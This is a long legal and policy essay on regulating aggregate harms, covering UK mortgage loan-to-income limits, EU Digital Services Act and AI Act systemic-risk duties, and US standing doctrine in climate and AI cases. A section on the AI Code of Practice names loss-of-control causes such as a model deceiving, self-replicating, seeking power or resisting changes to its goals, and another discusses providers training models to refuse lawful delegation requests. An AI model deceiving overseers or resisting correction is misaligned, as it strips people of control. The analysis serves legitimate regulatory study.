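Under the original rule, a British lender that made 1,000 mortgages a quarter could make up to 150 high ones. If it made 151, their share was 15.1% and the lender had broken the rule, even if the 151st loan was no riskier than the 150th because the borrower had the same income, deposit and house.

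Because the limit was a percentage, the lender couldn't tell which loan would breach it just by counting the high ones. If it made only 900 loans in the quarter, 150 high ones came to 16.7%, which was over the limit. It could lawfully make 151 high loans if it made at least 1,007 in total. Whether it had complied therefore depended partly on loans it had yet to make. The lender also couldn't know when, or whether, an offer would become a loan, because borrowers take weeks or months to complete a purchase and some never do.

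Regulators eased this problem in 2017. Under the Bank of England's *Amendments to the PRA's rules on loan to income ratios* (2017), lenders measured their share of high loans over the previous four quarters. A lender that had made 130 high loans in each of three quarters could then make 210 in the fourth, since the limit for the year was 600 out of 4,000 loans. The 601st high loan still broke the rule, but the lender had more time to anticipate the breach.

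Most lenders stayed well below 15% to avoid an accidental breach. Others didn't want to make many high loans, and they couldn't pass their unused allowance to a competitor that did. By mid-2025, high loans made up only about 9.7% of new lending. News Sniffer's *Bank of England rolls out looser mortgage rules to help first-time buyers* quotes Sam Woods, head of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and building societies. He said the unused capacity amounted to another 36,000 high loans to first-time buyers a year.

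### A limit on the whole market

In July 2025 the Financial Policy Committee kept the 15% limit for the market as a whole but recommended that regulators stop applying it to each lender. The PRA immediately let lenders opt out of their individual limits if they supplied details of their plans, according to the Bank of England's *PRA review of the LTI flow limit rule*. Final rules followed in 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the remaining mortgage lenders, set out the new policy in *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* (2026). The two regulators calculate the market's share every quarter, and the PRA publishes it.

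Suppose a market has only three lenders, and the two that make the fewest high loans decide to make more of them. The figures are invented.

| Lender | Loans a quarter | High loans before | High loans after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 800 (20%) |
| B | 4,000 | 400 (10%) | 600 (15%) |
| C | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 200 (10%) |
| Market | 10,000 | 1,300 (13%) | 1,600 (16%) |

Lender A would have broken the old rule from the start. Under the new rule, it can keep lending as it does until B and C expand. It is then the only lender that has to cut back, even though its own lending hasn't changed. This is fairer than it looks, because A had been using room under the limit that B and C were entitled to but hadn't wanted.

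Under the Bank of England's *Appendices to CP6/26* (2026), a draft published for consultation in April, the regulators would announce a fraction if the market's share looked likely to stay too high for more than one quarter. Every lender above 15% would then cut its excess by that fraction each quarter. With a fraction of one fifth, A would go from 20% to 19%, then 18.2%, 17.6% and 17%. If B and C made no further changes, the market's share would fall below 15% in the fourth quarter of cuts. Lenders below 15% would only have to avoid going above it.

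This method controls the total slowly. In the draft's examples, the market exceeds the limit in the third quarter, the regulators publish the figure midway through the fourth, and lenders first have to meet a lower target in the sixth. Lenders don't have to withdraw offers they have already made. The regulators can also decide that an excess is temporary and require nothing of lenders.

No individual loan breaks the new limit. When the market goes above 15%, A may still approve the next high loan if it brings its share down over the following quarters. Regulators can now use up more of the 15%, but any one transaction depends much less on the total than the 151st loan did.

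Lending at high loan-to-income ratios has grown quickly since the change. It reached 13.2% of new mortgages in the first quarter of 2026, up from 11.8% in the previous quarter, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Mortgage repayments to rise just 45 over the next two years* (2026). The four-quarter average was only 10.8%, but two more increases of the same size would take the quarterly figure past 15%. In November, Santander raised its maximum loan to six times salary for first-time buyers earning at least £45,000, matching Nationwide, Barclays, NatWest and HSBC (Loc, 2026, *Santander raises loan-to-income ratio to six times salary*).

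### Who is bound and who counts

All these limits bind the lender. A borrower who takes out a mortgage of five times her income has done nothing wrong, and if one bank has used up its allowance for such loans, she can try another. A British lender that broke the old rule risked action by its regulator, but the loan stayed valid. By contrast, a publican's promise to a brewery is invalid if the brewery has tied up too much of the market.

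The UK draft exempts small lenders from the limit and leaves their loans out of the market's share. To fall under this de minimis threshold, a lender must stay below either £150 million of lending or 300 mortgages a year for long enough. The lending figure was £100 million until July 2025 (FCA, 2025). The exemption seems harmless, since the Bank of England (2026) found that lenders above the threshold make about 99% of new residential mortgages, or 850,000 a year. An average of 76,000 of those were high relative to the borrower's income. Dutch officials would find it much harder to show that exempting small sources of nitrogen is harmless.

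The exclusions by type of loan matter more. The UK limit doesn't cover loans to landlords, second mortgages, or remortgages that leave the amount owed unchanged. A landlord who borrows heavily can therefore bid against a first-time buyer for the same flat without using any of the lender's allowance. Ireland and New Zealand avoid this by setting separate limits for landlords.

### What the limits have achieved

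The most detailed evidence comes from Ireland, which introduced its limits in February 2015 after a housing crash that had ruined its banks. The limits, which were stricter then, let most borrowers take out no more than 3.5 times their income and 80% of the home's value, with easier terms for first-time buyers. *The Anatomy of the Transmission of Macroprudential Policies* (Acharya, Bergant and colleagues, 2022) uses supervisors' records of individual loans to compare places and income groups by how close their borrowers had been to the new limits. Banks moved lending from poorer to richer borrowers and from cities to the countryside, and house prices grew more slowly in the hottest markets. This is good evidence that the limits weakened the loop between credit and prices. But the banks most affected by the limits also took more risk with corporate loans and securities, which the mortgage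 rules didn't cover.

Comparisons between countries are less precise. Kuttner and Shim (2016), in *Can Non-Interest Rate Policies Stabilize Housing Markets?*, studied 57 economies over more than three decades. When a country tightened its limit on loan repayments relative to income, housing credit growth slowed by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points over the next year. They found no reliable effect of such limits on house prices. Governments tend to tighten limits when credit is already booming, so the effect of the limits is hard to separate from the boom, and the estimates probably understate it.

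The UK's 15% rule allowed a closer test of whether borrowers go to other lenders, because it constrained some lenders and left others with plenty of room. Peydró, Rodriguez-Tous and colleagues (2024) tested this with the national register of mortgages in *Macroprudential Policy, Mortgage Cycles, and Distributional Effects*. Lenders close to the limit made fewer loans that were large relative to income, and charged more for them. Lenders with more room made up much of the difference, but not for people on low incomes, who ended up with less credit overall. House prices grew more slowly in areas that the rule affected more. After the 2016 Brexit referendum unsettled the housing market, prices in those areas held up better and low-income borrowers there defaulted less.

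So the rule seems to have made those areas safer, but poorer borrowers bore much of the burden. The study is also relevant to the 2025 change. An expert panel that reviewed the PRA's cost-benefit analysis asked whether removing individual limits would raise total lending at all if other lenders had already filled the gap. The increase to 13.2% suggests it has, though lenders were also competing harder for borrowers in those months.

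### First-time buyers

The rules are hardest on people who don't own a home yet, because existing owners can use the money from the home they sell. Today's Conveyancer reports that the average home in England and Wales cost 3.5 times the average salary in 1997 and 6.5 times in 2007, and that the ratio has stayed around that level since. At 6.5 times her salary, a home for somebody who earns £45,000 costs £292,500. She needs a deposit of £90,000 if she can borrow 4.5 times her salary, but £22,500 if she can borrow six times.

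First-time buyers received 53% of new mortgage lending in early 2025, compared with 33% before the financial crisis, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Borrowers to remain resilient even if they remortgage at higher rates* (2025). These figures include only people who got a loan, so they don't measure how many gave up or how many relied on their parents for the deposit.

Larger loans may help these buyers less than expected. Being able to borrow six times her salary gives a buyer an advantage if others can't, but if they all can and builders don't build more homes, much of the extra money will go to sellers. The government still wants more lending of this kind. In an October 2026 letter to the Bank, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), the Chancellor asked the committee to consider how the framework could better support home ownership without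 harming financial stability. A month later, the committee reported in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that higher interest rates and costs were reducing some households' financial headroom.

### Turning a total into a rule for one loan

Four things made it possible to refuse the 151st loan. The first was a way to measure the total. British lenders already reported every regulated mortgage to the FCA, so the regulators could count the high ones a few weeks after each quarter ended. Without those reports, they could not have enforced a limit on the market.

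The committee chose a limit of 15% to balance the risk of too much debt against the interests of people who could afford a large mortgage. No calculation shows that an economy is safe when 15% of loans are high and in danger when 16% are. The number is mostly a judgement, whereas a critical load for a heath has an ecological basis. The law could still work with the limit because it was definite.

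The choice needed an authority that could impose it. The committee makes recommendations, and the PRA can make binding rules under section 137G of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The draft amendments to the Bank of England's *PRA Rulebook* (2026) cite this power among others. Lenders that only the FCA supervises received guidance instead.

Finally, the regulators shared out the total by giving every lender the same percentage limit, so a large bank could make more high loans than a small building society. Each lender could check its compliance from its own books, without knowing what the others were doing. If every lender stayed within 15%, the market did too. Pollution budgets work the same way. The drawback was that cautious lenders left some of their allowance unused. Regulators could have let lenders sell their unused allowance to one another, as power companies trade emission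 allowances, which would have kept a firm limit for each lender. Instead, they chose to give lenders flexibility and publish the total.

Suppose a law-following AI approves mortgages under the original UK rule for the lender that makes 1,000 loans a quarter. It would approve the 150th high loan and refuse the 151st, unless it expected enough ordinary loans to bring the share back to 15%. To do this, it would need to know the lender's running count, including loans other AI loan officers had approved that morning. Under the present UK policy, it would also approve the 151st, and would refuse such loans only if the lender had set its own lower limit or the regulators had called for cuts.

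## EU duties on systemic risk for large platforms and general-purpose AI

Two EU laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 and the AI Act of 2024, require certain companies to look for and reduce the systemic risks that their own services or models create. British regulators could limit large mortgages because lenders already reported every loan. The harms that the EU laws deal with, such as damage to elections or to children's mental health, are much harder to count, and neither law sets a figure like 15%.

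### What a very large platform must do

The DSA's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. According to the law professor Steve Peers (2026), the threshold is 10% of the EU's population. The law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) counts 28 designated services. The Commission can designate a service based on its size alone, whereas the US council that designates financial firms has to find that a company could pose a danger.

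Under Article 34, a designated company must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including media pluralism and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
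- negative effects on public health and minors, gender-based violence, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

The company must consider how its service is designed, how it works and how people use it. Under Article 35, the company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, such as changing a recommendation algorithm or how it moderates content. Every year it must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance, and must publish the results. The Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

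### Three hundred lawful videos

Only the first group of risks depends on anything being illegal. Under the DSA's preamble, companies should also consider lawful information that contributes to the other risks.

Suppose a video platform shows a 14-year-old 300 videos about dieting in a week. Each video is lawful and would probably do her no harm on its own. Neither the people who posted the videos nor the platform has to take them down. But if the platform's algorithm tends to fill teenagers' feeds with such videos, the platform has to treat this as a risk to minors' health. It could reduce the risk by mixing in other subjects or turning off autoplay at night.

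The DSA therefore makes the platform answerable for the combined effect of many lawful items, but not for the combined effect of many platforms. If the girl spends an hour a day on each of five apps, each company has to assess only the effect of its own service, so none has to assess the effect of all five hours. A platform with 40 million users has none of these duties, even if its design is worse.

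### Enforcement of the Digital Services Act

The European Commission keeps a list of its enforcement steps, last updated on 6 November 2026. The table shows some of the main steps, including two taken after that date.

| Service | Step | Subject | Systemic-risk duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Binding commitments, August 2024 | Rewards for watching videos | Yes |
| X | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Misleading blue ticks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | No |
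| TikTok | Preliminary finding, February 2026 | Addictive design | Yes |
| Temu | €200 million fine, May 2026 | Assessing the risk of illegal products | Yes |
| AliExpress | €550 million fine, July 2026 | Assessing and reducing the risk of illegal products | Yes |
| Facebook and Instagram | Commitments, November 2026 | Tools for reporting illegal content and contesting moderation | No |
| Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding, December 2026 | Scam advertisements | Yes |

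The fine on X was the first under the DSA and is the best known, partly because the US Justice Department has asked to support X's court challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The fine concerned transparency and deceptive design, so it offers little guidance on aggregate harm.

The Temu decision imposed the first fine for a poor risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the online marketplace had relied on general information about e-commerce when it should have examined its own service. Temu hadn't properly considered whether its recommendations, or the influencers it paid, were spreading illegal products. A very high percentage of the chargers bought in test purchases for the Commission failed basic safety tests. In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's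 plan for a new assessment, which must use "reliable metrics" to check whether Temu's measures work (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026)).

The European Commission fined AliExpress for failing to reduce the risk as well as for failing to assess it. In the Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that "scale is not an excuse". The company plans to appeal, according to Oelofse's *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (2026).

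Both of these fines concerned products that were already illegal. The cases about lawful design are less advanced. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw a scheme that gave users points for watching videos, but the Commission never ruled that it was unlawful. The Commission's findings on infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations at TikTok, Facebook and Instagram are still preliminary. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) considers this scrutiny of design perhaps the most significant development of the period. That may be right, but a fine for a lawful feature would be much better evidence, and a court would still have to uphold it.

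A company also has some control over what its assessment covers. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of real people, including at least 23,000 images of children. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok as a risk, and one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 and had not decided the case by early December.

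The same question of scope will arise for ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly EU users of its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. They think the chat function may still count as a related system, which OpenAI would have to assess when its duties begin in January 2027. If it does, the assessment could cover how people rely on ChatGPT for political information. It would be less likely to cover a company's use of OpenAI's models to choose suppliers, because the company isn't using the designated service.

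### Which AI models carry systemic risk

The AI Act has separate duties for the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and on which other companies build products. The strictest duties apply only to models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines such a risk by three features:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
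- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the products and services built on the models.

A regulator can't easily test a new model for all this, so the Act presumes high-impact capabilities if the provider used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Engineers often estimate this figure with a rule of thumb:

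training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit, while training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the limit. The provider of a model over the limit can try to show that it poses no systemic risk.

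The Commission can also designate a smaller model after considering, among other things, how widely businesses use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But the Commission must still find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four duties:

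- to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, sale or use;
- to record serious incidents and report them to the regulators;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The duty to assess and mitigate risks matters most for aggregate harm, because it covers risks from a model's use. A provider can't ignore a risk merely because its customers' lawful use would cause it.

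These duties have applied since August 2025. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them, through its AI Office. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or recall the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

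An amendment approved in June 2026 postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education or the courts. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that these duties now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The amendment didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models.

### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't explain in detail how to assess a systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is meant to provide that detail. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that follows the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. A provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets Article 55.

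During the drafting, people disagreed about whether the Code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal attention to harms such as discrimination. The result was a compromise, according to Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. Every signatory has to assess four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
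- loss of control;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must also look for risks beyond the four named ones. It starts from the five broad types in the Act's definition, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then examines the features of each risk it has listed to decide which are systemic. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will use this procedure much.

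### Does a gradual loss of human influence count?

The Code's "loss of control" risk concerns people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The causes mentioned include deception, self-replication, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals, all of which are things a model does. This description does not cover gradual disempowerment through diffuse delegation, in which people hand over decisions to models that may be perfectly obedient.

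In the example of the 10,000 firms, each firm can switch off its purchasing agent at any time, but it then can't find anyone to do the work. The Code is about control over a model, while the firms have lost control over their purchasing. It would therefore stretch the text to argue that a society has lost the ability to shut down a model if it can no longer manage without it.

The Act's general definition offers a better argument. Losing the ability to take decisions back from AI could be a negative effect on society as a whole, and it could spread through thousands of products built on a few models. The Code also lists features that make a risk more likely to be systemic. Two of them, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal, fit gradual disempowerment well, but another, high velocity, fits badly. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from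 the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes slow but large-scale erosion within society among systemic risks and gives growing polarisation on social media as an example.

The hardest part of the definition to satisfy is the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues consider three readings:

- The type of risk must exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
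- The risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.
- The risk must come from something the most advanced models can do, even if older models can do it too.

They would prefer the last reading because it covers the most, but conclude that the middle one fits the Act, the Code and the Commission's guidelines best.

On the middle reading, a gradual loss of influence might count as systemic at first but not later. Suppose the tipping point for the 10,000 firms is 60%, and they would let an older model make 40% of their purchasing decisions and the most advanced models 70%. Only the most advanced models create the danger, so it is specific to them. Two years later, the firms would let cheap, ordinary models make 70% too. The danger is at least as great, but no longer specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem".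 They propose defining systemic risk separately from deciding which models should carry extra duties, which would remove the problem.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. This requirement might exclude a loss of political influence that had little economic effect, though Hacker and colleagues argue for a broad reading in which fundamental rights are part of the law that establishes the market. Replacing most of an industry's buyers would probably meet the requirement even on a narrow reading.

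The Act covers "reasonably foreseeable" harm and doesn't require certainty. A provider could also object that gradual disempowerment doesn't meet this standard because it is still only a prediction. But a provider that sees its customers dismissing the staff who could replace its model would find it hard to claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

So a provider could reasonably include the loss of human influence in its assessment, but it would be hard to prove that the Act requires this. The AI Office could settle much of this question by publishing guidance. As of early 2026, it had issued none specifically on AI agents, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

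### Adding up harms that nobody suffers individually

Legislators and companies often measure a widespread harm by adding up what happens to each person, such as by counting the loan applications a model wrongly rejects. Hacker and colleagues distinguish this sum from a collective harm, in which an institution stops working properly and the damage exceeds the total of the individual losses. They also consider a harm's scale, whether it is reversible, and whether it can spread in ways that are hard to predict.

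Delegation is an extreme case of a collective harm. Each of the 10,000 firms may save money by handing its purchasing to an AI agent, so the effects on individual firms add up to a gain. A provider that looked only at its customers' complaints would find nothing wrong. To find the harm, it would have to check whether the industry could still go back to making its own purchasing decisions, which no single customer has a reason to ask.

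Testing each agent separately doesn't help much either. Darius and colleagues point out that good behaviour by every component doesn't guarantee a good result for the whole system. In one of their scenarios, AI agents trading energy on an electricity grid start to follow one another and make the market volatile. The scenarios are constructed, so they show how such a harm could arise but not how likely it is. But the same reasoning applies to an industry in which every agent buys exactly what its firm asked for.

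The AI Act mostly regulates the components. Nannini and colleagues explain that when one company builds an agent on another company's model, the law treats the model and the agent as separate objects. The model's provider has the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The agent's provider and the firm that uses it have substantial duties mainly if the agent is high-risk, which depends on what it does. For example, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that orders office supplies ordinarily isn't, even if every firm in the country uses it.

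Gardhouse and colleagues call the result a "many hands" problem, because responsibility for an agent is spread over several companies and none of them has all the information. A model's provider may know how much its model is used but not what for, while a firm using the model knows which decisions it has delegated but not which ones its competitors have. All of these companies could fulfil their duties without anyone calculating what share of an industry's decisions people still make.

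Dividing the use among many models would make this worse. Article 55 requires a provider to assess the risks from its own model. If 20 providers each served 5% of an industry, each could argue that its model alone would never bring the industry to the tipping point. A provider with 35% of the industry's decisions would find that argument harder to make. The EU's test for beer contracts starts with the whole market and then turns to one brewery's share, but neither the DSA nor the AI Act has a comparable rule for harm that several providers cause together.

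### A duty on the provider and a refusal by the model

If a provider concludes that delegation to its model is a systemic risk, Article 55 requires it to mitigate the risk but lets it choose how. The Code's examples of safety measures include training a model to refuse certain requests, so the provider could train its model to decline to take over the last human-run part of a firm's purchasing. It could also train the model to flag the problem, for instance by suggesting that the firm keep two experienced buyers to handle a tenth of the orders.

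Flagging is probably better than refusing in most cases. A refusal would burden the customer, who could go to another provider, as some borrowers did under the UK's mortgage limit. The industry would then be just as dependent on AI. A warning wouldn't stop a determined customer either, but it would give a firm information it couldn't get any other way. The provider could also publish how many decisions its customers had delegated, which would help regulators estimate the total.

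Such a refusal would have a legal basis, because the provider would be carrying out a duty that the legislature imposed. This partly answers O'Keefe and colleagues' objection to limits that developers choose for themselves, but Article 55 contains no rule for deciding which delegations are too many, so the provider would still have to decide that.

The model has no duty under either law. Article 55 of the AI Act binds the company that provides the model, and the customer's request stays lawful even if the provider has failed to assess the risk. The Act therefore gives a law-following AI no reason of its own to refuse. The provider could train the AI to refuse as a safety measure, but if the provider had done nothing, the AI would accept.

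Suppose a law-following AI runs the recommendations for a designated video platform. It would refuse to turn off a night-time limit on autoplay for teenagers if the platform had no other adequate measure against that risk, because the company would then be in breach of Article 35. If it drafted the yearly assessment, it would refuse to leave out the effect of 300 dieting videos in a week. But if the platform's measures were adequate, the AI would show a girl one more lawful dieting video, even if it knew she had just watched similar ones on other apps for four hours.

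## Who may sue over a harm that everyone shares

The European Commission can fine a platform under the Digital Services Act without identifying anyone the platform hurt, but a private plaintiff in a US federal court must show that the defendant hurt her in particular. This requirement, called standing, is a serious obstacle for victims of an aggregate harm, because the harm comes from many contributors and is often spread thinly over many people.

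### Injury, causation and redress

In *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), the US Supreme Court refused to hear a taxpayer's challenge to federal grants for reducing deaths among mothers and infants. She shared her interest in the Treasury's money with millions of others, and any effect on her future taxes was tiny and uncertain. Frothingham couldn't sue because her loss was so small, yet Filburn could be penalized even though his contribution to the wheat surplus was also tiny.

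The modern test comes from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A plaintiff must show:

- an injury that is concrete, personal to her, and either actual or imminent;
- causation, meaning that the injury is fairly traceable to what the defendant did;
- redress, meaning that a ruling in her favour would probably help.

Two members of the wildlife group had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, and hoped to go back some day to see crocodiles, elephants and leopards that American-funded projects might threaten. They had no actual plans to return, so Justice Scalia found no imminent injury. Congress had said that "any person" could sue under the Endangered Species Act, but the Court held that Congress couldn't open the federal courts to people with only a generalised grievance, meaning a complaint only that the government was breaking the law.

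Later rulings made the first requirement stricter. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to lenders and other businesses. Only those 1,853 could claim damages for the false alerts, because a misleading file that nobody reads hasn't yet hurt anyone. A risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction if it is substantial and imminent enough, but not, by itself, a claim for damages.

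In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion sued to restrict the abortion pill mifepristone. They neither prescribed nor took it, and the Court held unanimously that they had no standing. Their associations argued that they had spent money opposing the drug's regulators. Justice Kavanaugh answered that an organisation can't "spend its way into standing". He also accepted that perhaps nobody could sue over the regulators' decision, in which case opponents would have to persuade Congress or the voters.

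In two more recent decisions, the Supreme Court allowed suits by plaintiffs whose stake set them apart from the public. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers could challenge California's vehicle emission rules because fewer petrol cars would mean lower fuel sales. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), a candidate could challenge the counting of late-arriving postal votes. Every voter has an interest in a lawful count, but the majority thought a candidate's interest was different. The fuel case suggests that a company that loses money because of a rule against an aggregate harm can sue more easily than the people the rule protects.

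Claims about AI face the same test. The legal blog Inside Class Actions describes *Thele v. Google*, a July 2026 ruling by a federal court in California. The plaintiffs said that Google had switched on its Gemini assistant by default in its email, chat and video services, and that Gemini "could have" gathered sensitive details about them. The court wanted to know what Gemini had actually done with their data.

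### Harms that are widespread but concrete

People can have standing to sue over a harm even when many others share it. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat a pro-Israel lobbying organisation as a political committee, which would have forced the organisation to publish its donors and spending. Millions of other voters lacked the same information. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion held that the group could sue because a statute entitled them to the information and it would help them vote. He compared the case to a mass accident, in which each victim can sue regardless of how many others were hurt. The Court rejects standing based on injuries that are both widely shared and abstract, such as harm to the general interest in seeing the law obeyed.

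*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) went further, because the contribution at issue was small as well. The EPA had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Massachusetts argued that the warming climate was raising the sea and flooding state-owned land. The whole American transport sector produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and new cars produced only part of that.

Justice Stevens, writing for five justices, held that the state had standing. Its loss of coastline was a concrete injury even though other coasts were shrinking too. The EPA's refusal to regulate contributed to the loss, and regulation would slow it somewhat, whatever China and India did. Stevens reasoned that if courts considered only measures large enough to solve a whole problem, hardly any regulation could be defended, since regulators usually deal with large problems in steps. He added that states deserve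 "special solicitude" because they gave up some of their powers when they joined the Union.

Chief Justice Roberts dissented, joined by three colleagues. He thought that global warming harmed humanity in general and so couldn't be a personal injury to Massachusetts. He also found the link between car emissions and the loss of coastline too weak. American vehicles produced about 4% of all greenhouse gas emissions, the rule would cover only new vehicles, and growing emissions elsewhere would probably outweigh any reduction. He concluded that nobody could say a ruling would save any particular stretch of beach. In his view, the majority had invented the special treatment of states to get around these problems.

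Roberts is right that a court couldn't trace any lost beach to American cars. But his test would excuse every contributor for the same reason, which is the usual difficulty with an aggregate harm. Stevens avoided this problem by asking whether the contribution made the injury worse, much as Judge Sawyer had done with the mining debris.

The decision stands, but it has lost some of its force. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), which denied two states standing to challenge immigration policy, Justice Neil Gorsuch advised lower courts not to rely on "special solicitude". The EPA has also revived the argument from small shares. In February 2026 it repealed its finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public, partly on the ground that eliminating all emissions of these gases from American vehicles would have no material effect on the climate.

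Private plaintiffs have done worse than Massachusetts. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a federal appeals court accepted that federal policy contributed to climate change, which was injuring the 21 young plaintiffs. It still dismissed their case, reasoning that no judge could draw up and supervise a plan to phase out the country's fossil fuels.

### Special injury and attorneys general

Judges developed a similar limit for public nuisance centuries earlier. A private person can sue only if she has suffered a special injury, one different in kind from that of the rest of the public. In an English case of 1536, a judge gave the example of a trench dug across a highway. People can't sue over having to go round it, but a rider who falls in at night can sue for that injury. Another judge in the case would have allowed no private claim, because he feared that if one traveller could sue, a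 hundred could.

Oddly, the rule lets fewer people sue over a harm when it is spread more evenly. After an oil spill off Maine in 1972, a federal court let commercial fishermen and clam diggers sue but turned away shops and hotels that had lost tourists. Edwards Woodruff could easily have sued under this rule, since the mines' debris had damaged his own farmland and buildings. But someone who suffers the same harm as everyone else can't bring the claim, however much she has lost.

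Public officials fill part of this gap. An attorney general can sue over a public nuisance on behalf of everyone, without showing a special injury. Florida's attorney general has used this power against OpenAI, and his complaint relies on his authority to enforce the state's consumer law and common law in the public interest. Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts, including public nuisance, unfair trade practices, negligence and defective products.

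Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that in September Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, so the suit may have had an effect before any ruling. Eight other states sued the company in October, seeking a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

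Attorneys general may also choose not to sue. They have limited budgets and many possible defendants, and in most states they have to win elections. A slow harm with no identifiable victims is unlikely to be their first priority.

### Montana and Switzerland

Courts outside the federal system can be more willing to let people sue over a shared harm. In *Held v. Montana* (2024), 16 young people challenged a state law that forbade agencies to consider greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. Montana's constitution gives its people a right to a clean and healthful environment. The state replied that everybody shared the alleged injury and that Montana's emissions were too small to affect the climate.

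Montana's Supreme Court ruled against the state by six votes to one. It held that the plaintiffs could sue even though other Montanans suffered the same injury, and that they didn't have to prove their victory would cool the planet. They had challenged a law that stopped the state from considering its own contribution to climate change, and striking down that law would remedy the wrong. In dissent, Justice Jim Rice objected that the plaintiffs were in the same position as the general public and hadn't challenged any particular project.

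The constitutional right explains much of the difference from *Juliana*. The remedy was also far more modest, because Montana's judges only had to strike down one statute.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a country's duty to limit its emissions in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, whose heatwaves are especially dangerous for older people. Switzerland emits roughly 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gases, but the court rejected the argument that this was a "drop in the ocean". It reasoned that each state has its own share of responsibility and can't escape it by pointing to what other states do or fail to do.

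The judges also relaxed the test for causation. The women only had to show that reasonable measures, which the government had failed to take, had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that they would have been safe if Switzerland had acted. By 16 votes to one, the court found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had never worked out how much it could still emit.

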